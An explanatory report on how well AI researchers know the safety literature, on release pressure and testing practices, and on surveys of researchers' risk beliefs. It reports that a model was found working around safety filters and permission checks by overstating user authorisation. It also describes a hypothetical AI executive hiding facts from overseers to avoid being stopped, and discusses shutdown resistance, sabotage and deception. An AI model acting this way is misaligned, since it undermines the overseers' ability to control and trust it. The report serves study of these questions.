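# AI researchers' awareness of safety and the pressure to release capable systems quickly

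## What the gap is and how an AI model gets released

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or goals their makers did not intend. Most AI experts seem to share the worry behind this research without knowing much about the research itself. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

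Many AI researchers also work for companies that gain from releasing capable systems early. Release pressure is the push from competitors, investors, customers or managers to put a model into use early. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Companies may hurry partly because their staff have not read the safety literature. But a researcher could know that literature well and have no say over a launch date, or could have read all of it and think it mistaken.

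### The people and the terms

"AI researcher" covers people with very different jobs. Academics publish papers on methods and seldom release a product. Company researchers design and train new models. Product engineers turn a trained model into something customers can use, and some have no part in training it. Safety specialists study the risks full time, in universities, companies or independent groups. About two thirds of Field's respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, so the survey's results for "AI experts" mostly describe academics. They support only weak conclusions about engineers working to a launch date at a frontier company, meaning one that trains models among the most capable of their time.

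Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is only part of safety research, because a model that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a weapon. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. It has to be defined by its aim because a single result can serve both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully removes one source of accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. Counting safety papers or safety staff therefore requires some debatable judgments.

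People also dispute what "safety" should include. Some researchers put present harms first, such as biased decisions and fraud. Others worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Even the 17 safety specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) disagreed about which dangers matter most. A researcher who has spent ten years on bias in lending software may not recognise any terms from the literature on loss of control, and so could count as ignorant of safety under some definitions but not others.

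### From training to internal use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, and can filter out duplicates, private information and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Rushed work at this stage is hard to correct later, because a developer who wants to change the base model's training data may have to train the model again.

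The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The amount of computation and the supply of chips largely determine how long pretraining takes, so a manager who wants an earlier release will probably find more time to cut in the later stages. By then the company has spent heavily on a model that earns nothing until people use it.

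Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they do not. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where right answers are easy to verify. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. This cycle has no natural end, so someone has to decide when the model is good enough, and they can choose to stop a week sooner. Engineers then build the model into a working system, adding filters that block harmful requests or answers and software that lets the model use tools.

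A company's own staff are often the first to use a new model. A company's use of a model it has not released to the public is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats sabotage by misaligned AI as a near-term concern mainly for systems used heavily inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore covers both review before internal deployment and monitoring of internal use.

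Internal use can also serve as a trial. Before releasing its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found through monitoring that the model was working around safety filters and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A company in a hurry could start using a model internally before finishing this kind of check, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because the date on which employees began to rely on a model is not usually public.

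### Testing and the decision to release

A safety evaluation tests, usually before release, whether a model can or will do something dangerous. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, then judges the risk from the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. Some tests use a variant without the usual safeguards, because a model's refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show how well it could answer.

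Tests with people take longer than automated tests, which are comparatively easy to rerun once built. For Mythos 5.1, experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). In another exercise, five biologists paired with specialists in language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

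A company can save time on such testing in several ways. It can skip the trials with people, as Anthropic sometimes does for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It can test an early snapshot and assume that the final version behaves similarly. It can also put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, but a low score may then reflect a weak test. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, though it thought they were unlikely to have greatly underestimated them. Outside evaluation also takes time, since evaluators need access to the model before launch if their findings are to affect the decision. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, and outside evaluators contributed to its risk assessment and launch decision.

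The results then have to meet some standard. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which safeguards must be in place before it proceeds with a model that has particular dangerous abilities. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. For these models, Anthropic promises measures including programs that screen requests and answers, controls on who may bypass the screening, a continuing search for "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and security against theft of the weights. A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons.

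Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower of these thresholds, while conceding that nobody could be fully confident it had. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but still restricted access to some of the model's biological abilities. A framework of this kind structures the decision but leaves much of it to the judgement of the people making it.

Those people are part of the company. Its framework is voluntary and focuses on catastrophic risks. The company wrote it in 2023 and completely rewrote it in February 2026. A few governments have begun to require parts of such practices by law. Some internal checks involve bodies above management. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's board and a separate body of trustees must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly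 on marginal risk, meaning the danger the company's model adds to the danger already posed by other developers' models. The researcher who ran the evaluation supplies evidence for the decision but does not necessarily have a vote.

A company also has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those areas must apply for Mythos. Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can pause general release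 without also pausing training or internal use.

### What outsiders see, and when

A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a "model card". The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics including weapons, hacking, deception and ordinary performance at work. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports at intervals, which assess all its models together. The system card contains some unflattering findings. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But the card comes out with the model, so most readers can examine the evidence only after the company has decided to release it. A company short of time could also publish a less detailed card, or publish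 it late.

Companies continue to work on safeguards after release. They watch for misuse, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and retrain or adjust the system. In a strategy called iterative deployment, a company releases systems in steps and repairs safeguards as real use exposes problems. There is a decent argument for this strategy, since tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world, and some faults will only appear in real use. Its weakness is that harm may occur before the repair. It also does not suit models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards.

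### Three explanations and their remedies

Researchers may not know the safety literature. A computer vision specialist has no more professional reason to follow alignment research than an ordinary programmer has to follow cryptography. If ignorance is the problem, courses, readable introductions and conference sessions should help, and people who learn the material should think and act differently.

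Researchers may instead know the safety arguments and disagree with them. Some find loss of control far-fetched, and others accept that it is possible but consider present harms more urgent. Repeating the arguments will do little to persuade either group. Experiments might, if they test the disputed point, such as whether models resist being switched off. Where the evidence cannot settle the disagreement, people on both sides still need an acceptable way to decide what to release. The sceptics could also be right, in which case part of the gap needs no remedy.

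Researchers may also know about a safety concern and agree that it matters, but be unable to act. An engineer might want two more weeks of testing when a manager has already announced the release date. A company can be in a similar position. Anthropic's policy describes a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses to add protections, the others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace. More knowledge would change little in either case. The engineer needs protection when they object, or an employer that rewards caution, and the company needs rules or agreements that also bind its rivals.

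People can fit more than one of these groups. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a commercial race to the bottom as "very real" and wants the field to slow down, which suggests that Amodei is constrained by competition. But Amodei also considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because of the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. An agreement among companies would not resolve this disagreement with people who want a halt.

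The explanations can also produce one another. An engineer with no influence over release dates has little reason to read about alignment, and neither does someone who thinks the subject is science fiction. Low familiarity in a survey is therefore compatible with all three. Telling them apart requires evidence on whether people who know the literature still disagree with its warnings, and whether those who accept the warnings manage to change what their employers release.

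## How many AI researchers know the safety literature

Hardly anyone has measured what AI researchers know about safety research. The most direct attempt is Field's survey, in which researchers rated how well they knew particular terms from the literature. The survey is small, and Field misstates its most striking result in the abstract, but it is fair evidence that someone can be an expert in machine learning and have barely encountered the main ideas of AI safety. The evidence that this ignorance makes people sceptical of the risks is much weaker.

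### Eight terms and a five-step scale

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students and the safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the work. Respondents needed either graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience.

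About 25 of the 111 respondents probably skipped the question about their occupation. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), not 111.

Respondents rated their familiarity with each term on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". Nobody checked the accuracy of these self-ratings.

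Four of the terms came from reviews of the safety literature. "The AI alignment problem" is the most general, and Field defines it in terms of human values and interests, a broader standard than the intentions of developers and users. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people. Training a model on human judgements of its answers stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Giving the human judge an AI assistant might help.

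"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with different goals would have reason to use some of the same means. For example, a system with almost any goal, whether making money or curing a disease, will do worse at it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people doing that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. "Coherent extrapolated volition", the most specialised of the four, is a proposal that AI systems should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to reflect, instead of what people now say they want.

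For comparison, Field took four terms from machine-learning courses at Stanford. "Machine learning algorithms" and logistic regression, a basic method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, are elementary. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest errors on its training data. Markov random fields represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The table gives the share of people who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

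| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

More than 40% of respondents barely knew empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of their own subject, so low familiarity with a technical term is not unusual in itself. Field rated empirical risk minimisation as difficult as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence, but 26% of academics were unfamiliar with it, compared with 63% and 70% for the two safety terms. The difference probably arises partly because lecturers teach empirical risk minimisation to graduate students, many of whom would have to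 find a review of the safety literature themselves.

### The 21% figure

According to the results section of Field's paper, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, and another 16% knew a little. The other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least about 37% of respondents had heard of the term. Field's abstract mistakenly gives this share as only 21%. Field makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, giving the share who had heard of it as 8%. That is the share who knew it at least fairly well, and 23% knew at least a little about it.

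The wrong version has spread to other sources, including a script on the website The Right Questions (2026), which repeats that only 21% "had even heard of" the idea. The error matters because an introduction may be all that researchers need if they have never come across an idea, but it may not do much for those who recognise the name and have never looked into it, since they have already passed up at least one chance to learn more. Field's published figures combine these two groups, so they don't show which is larger.

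Respondents were more familiar with the more general terms. About 47% knew the alignment problem at least fairly well, and 67% knew at least a little about it. The figures for scalable oversight were 23% and 42%.

Even the correct 21% is a rough estimate. With 111 respondents, its standard error is the square root of 0.21 × 0.79 / 111, or about 0.039, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 29%. This interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes the respondents were a random sample of the people Field wanted to know about, but nine in ten of those people did not reply.

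If people who knew instrumental convergence well were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 21% in the sample would imply a true share of about 12%. If they were half as likely, the true share would be about 35%. The safety researchers from the fellowship also raise the figure. If all eight of them knew the term well, about 15 of the other 103 respondents (15%) did. Most machine-learning researchers could know this idea well only if those who did were much less likely to reply than those who didn't.

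### Whether these were the right terms

A researcher can understand an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, while 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". These groups add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have accepted something close to the term's conclusion without knowing much about the term. Agreement differed little by occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36.

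Two of the four safety terms, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition, also come from theoretical work on how very advanced systems would or should behave. This work has become a small part of the field. An analysis of AI paper topics in *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, work on robustness, defences, threats and the control of dangerous abilities grew from 18% to 60%. Some of the yearly shares rest on fewer than 50 papers, but the direction is clear enough. A safety expert who works full-time on stopping jailbreaks could therefore answer "never heard of it" for half the terms on Field's list.

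Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that a much larger survey of AI authors had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Field's list of recipients came mostly from NeurIPS. None of the four safety terms concerns fairness or privacy, so a specialist in either subject could get a low score.

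It would be reasonable to drop coherent extrapolated volition from the test, but the objection is weaker for the other terms. Scalable oversight is a practical problem for anyone who trains models on human judgements, and 58% of respondents barely knew the term. "The alignment problem" is used by more than one school, and a third of respondents barely knew it.

A researcher can also agree that self-preservation will "spontaneously emerge" without understanding instrumental convergence. In the theory, a system protects itself because doing so helps it achieve some other goal, so it needs no survival drive. Someone who knows only the conclusion might think that developers can avoid the danger by not building in a survival instinct, which is the mistake the argument is meant to correct. The test probably understates what researchers know about AI risk in general, but it is a decent measure of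 how few have studied these particular arguments.

### Older and newer measures

Field based the survey's statements of opinion on transcripts of earlier interviews by Vael Gates. In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Gates spoke to 97 machine-learning researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another large conference. In these interviews, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Computer-vision researchers were the least likely to know of AI safety, and reinforcement-learning researchers were more likely than most.

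In 2022, 41% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of alignment, and in Field's later survey 67% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Awareness very likely rose, given how much more people talked about AI after ChatGPT, but we can't tell from these figures how much. Gates asked a yes-or-no question in conversation, while Field collected self-ratings online from a sample that included a group of safety fellows.

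No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers what they know or have read about safety. Field's paper came out in 2025, but its answers are probably about two years old by now. Several newer studies cover related subjects but not this one. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 69 academics, 33 industry professionals and members of the public in 2025. They asked people to rate their general and technical knowledge of AI, but not about their knowledge of safety research. They removed self-described practitioners who scored below 3 out of 5.

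Other studies recruited people who already worked on the subject. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The 93 people who answered the survey in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) all described themselves as working on AI safety or ethics. Neither sample can show what a typical machine-learning researcher knows. The survey in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reached more than 4,000 researchers, but it measured what worried them most rather than their knowledge of safety research.

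Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined each key term for participants when it first came up. This sensibly kept everyone talking about the same thing, but it also made it impossible to find out who already knew the terms.

There is almost no evidence on how well employees of frontier companies know the safety literature, and nobody has measured it. They may well know more than the academics in Field's sample, because their employers publish safety policies and many of them work alongside safety teams.

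### Does ignorance make researchers sceptical?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. In the survey, people who knew instrumental convergence better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but the correlation of −0.23 is weak. A linear relationship between the two answers accounts for only about 5% of the variation in either one (the square of the correlation). With 111 respondents, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the share could be as high as 16% or close to zero.

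Field also found that 15% of people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. The gap is probably real, but the first group had only about 26 people (23% of 111), so the 15% is about four people. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. This smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

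The safety researchers' average ratings on the statements are all whole numbers divided by seven, so the group probably had only seven people. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the group averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. Its members study the terms professionally, and most came from a programme for people who wanted to work on AI safety.

As a rough calculation, suppose the seven rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and that the standard deviation of familiarity was about 1.2 points, as it was for the opinions. The correlation would then be about −0.14 even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other respondents. More than half of Field's correlation could therefore arise because safety researchers, unsurprisingly, know about safety and worry about it.

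Even a strong correlation would not show which came first. People who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary. They could also get both the worry and the vocabulary from friends and colleagues. An experiment can avoid this problem, and Field ran one within the survey. Software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading.

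Participants' answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Field interprets this as a sign of settled world views, which may be right, but the experiment was too weak to establish it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, Field could reliably have detected only a large difference between two passages, of about 0.8 standard deviations. The readings also took less than five minutes, far too little time to learn the safety literature.

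The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much more demanding test. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, making forecasts and arguing with the other side. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the growing public and political attention to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

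These sceptics were not typical AI researchers. Nine of the 11 were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the institute had picked both groups because they disagreed so strongly. The result doesn't show how 11 computer-vision specialists would respond to 80 hours with the same material, but it is consistent with an earlier and longer tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share their best arguments over four months, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

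The eight-week project also identified some of the two groups' disagreements. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their minds if real systems showed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. Someone who reasons this way could read all the literature on instrumental convergence and still want experimental evidence.

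Researchers in the field give reasons too. Gates put the argument about shutdown to the interviewees, using the example of an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. Such a system might learn to leave inconvenient facts out of its memos so that nobody would stop it. Of the 91 who responded, 55 accepted the argument at some point. Those who rejected it most often replied that designers would not set the system's goals that way, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs an argument of the second kind, that there will be checkpoints where people can intervene. These replies may be wrong, but the interviewees who gave them had heard the argument.

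Interviewees who had heard of AI alignment were only modestly more likely to accept a separate argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Somewhat more than 60% of them accepted it, compared with a little over half of those new to the term. Of the 55 interviewees who accepted it, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Field and colleagues report that among the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, even though many of the 25 had published on automated AI research. People who know a subject well can still disagree about it, and their views seem to be related to where they work.

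The best evidence that explanation can change minds also comes from Gates. Five or six months after the interviews, 82 people answered a follow-up email, and 42 of them (51%) said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and a lasting effect does not necessarily mean agreement. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had.

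Only 12 of the 82 interviewees said the interview had led them to take new action in their work. None of the 12 was among the 13 who had said they might be interested in working on alignment.

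## What researchers say matters and how much safety work the field does

In surveys, most AI researchers say safety should be a higher priority, yet safety research makes up only a few per cent of the field's publications. Perhaps researchers don't act on their beliefs, or something stops them. The comparison may also mean little, because the surveys and the paper counts seldom define safety the same way. When researchers can name any concern, only a small minority name extinction or loss of control.

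### Three surveys

The clearest support for safety comes from a 2019 survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, 17% of those contacted that autumn. Of these, 68% said that AI safety should have a higher priority. The figure was 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but the definition of safety changed in between, so part of the increase may come from the wording. The 2019 definition covered making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who wants driverless cars to recognise stop signs in the snow could support giving that work higher priority without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

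The same researchers rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was to manage particular problems over the next ten years. Almost all the problems averaged about 2.5. The researchers didn't have to choose between problems, so they could rate biased courts, unsafe cars and mass surveillance all as important.

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, and all also gave a probability for "extremely bad outcomes". The median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts'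 *FAQ* on its methods.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three surveys and the one Responsible AI UK described, gives a calmer picture. The team, from University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They took names from an online archive of research papers, so the sample includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organisations.

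Of these researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% covers quite different views, since someone who expects both enormous benefits and enormous dangers might well call them balanced. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

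They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, and put some answers in two or three. The table gives a selection.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Other misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
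| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 3% of respondents who put existential risk first. That figure is decent evidence that few researchers think about extinction first, but it is a poor measure of how many care about safety. The last five rows of the table all contain worries that a specialist in loss of control would recognise. They add up to 12%, so between 4% and 12% of respondents named at least one of them, depending on how many answers fell into several categories. Malicious use, the most common worry, is also a major subject of safety research.

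### Why a worry and a probability give different pictures

A median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction is compatible with 3% of researchers naming extinction as their greatest worry. Suppose that 100 researchers all put that chance at 5% and also believe that AI is already spreading misinformation during elections. If they all name misinformation as their greatest worry, none will name extinction, though their median estimate is still 5%. The question about greatest worries ranks a person's fears against each other, so it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

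Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may still name it as their first concern, because so much would be lost.

The questions also prompt people differently. A researcher answering an open-ended question writes down whatever comes to mind, but one asked for the probability of extinction has to consider it, possibly for the first time, and enter a number. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that a probability given in a survey is weak evidence that the person takes that outcome into account when making decisions, and suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't take it into account.

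The format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, and it makes a simple entry error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the 5% is a considered estimate.

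### The dispute over method

Critics of the AI Impacts survey mostly object to its questions. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that some of them required people to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey described no mechanism by which extinction would happen.

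AI Impacts has responded mainly to a different criticism, that people worried about AI were more likely to answer the survey. It invited every author it could find from six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and paid respondents. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so large numbers of sceptics can't have quit when they reached the questions on extinction.

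The best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline result comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median estimate was also 5%. This makes the sample more credible but the forecast less so. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't rest on much analysis. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, but argues correctly that they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

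AI Impacts has also criticised the UCL survey for its low response rate, for reporting no effort to measure non-response bias and for leaving out about 20% of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. They say they used only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, and they accept that their respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

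AI Impacts makes the stronger argument about sampling, but the UCL team has a good case for its open question, which lets researchers describe the problem in their own terms. The UCL survey's sampling faults also matter less for its main finding, because the people who ignored the email would have to differ enormously from those who answered to bring 3.4% anywhere near a majority.

Both surveys are now old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This question differs from the earlier ones, since someone could want a slower pace because of jobs or misinformation. But the result fits poorly with the idea that most researchers are content, and opinion may well have shifted since the summer of 2024.

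### AI as a normal technology

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect people and institutions to keep control of AI as it spreads, and they think the most important dangers will come from what people do with it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

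Their argument against catastrophic misalignment starts from how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system has to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that takes its instructions too literally should fail early.

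A deceptive system could behave well in minor jobs and cause harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, and better AI helps them detect deceit. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos 5.1 was working around safety filters, which partly supports their view, though monitoring would miss a system that misbehaved only when nobody was watching.

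The essay makes a similar argument about misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or let attackers through. Email filters and secure browsers are better places to stop phishing. If most defences belong outside the model, much of the work that protects people from AI will not look like alignment research. The essay also criticises safety researchers for concentrating on harmful abilities and knowing surprisingly little about how criminals use AI.

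Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation is likely to show that it was zero all along. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on bias, job losses, inequality and concentrated power, which they expect AI to make worse even if it stays under control.

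If they are right, a researcher who works on fraud or discrimination is already working on the important risks, and part of the gap between concern and action disappears. Some researchers may have considered the same arguments as alignment specialists and reasonably chosen to work on something else.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since astronomers ruled out the danger by studying it closely. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more money for research on risks, including joint projects between people who disagree. Their position has also developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, and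 include alignment in a broad set of defences. The dispute is now largely about how much of the effort should go to alignment.

The UCL answers support this reading only in part. Nearly a quarter of them mentioned misuse or careless use, as the "normal technology" view would predict. But 51% of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking. Researchers who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their top worry, but only 5% did, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. A researcher can expect artificial general intelligence and still worry more about current problems such as fraud.

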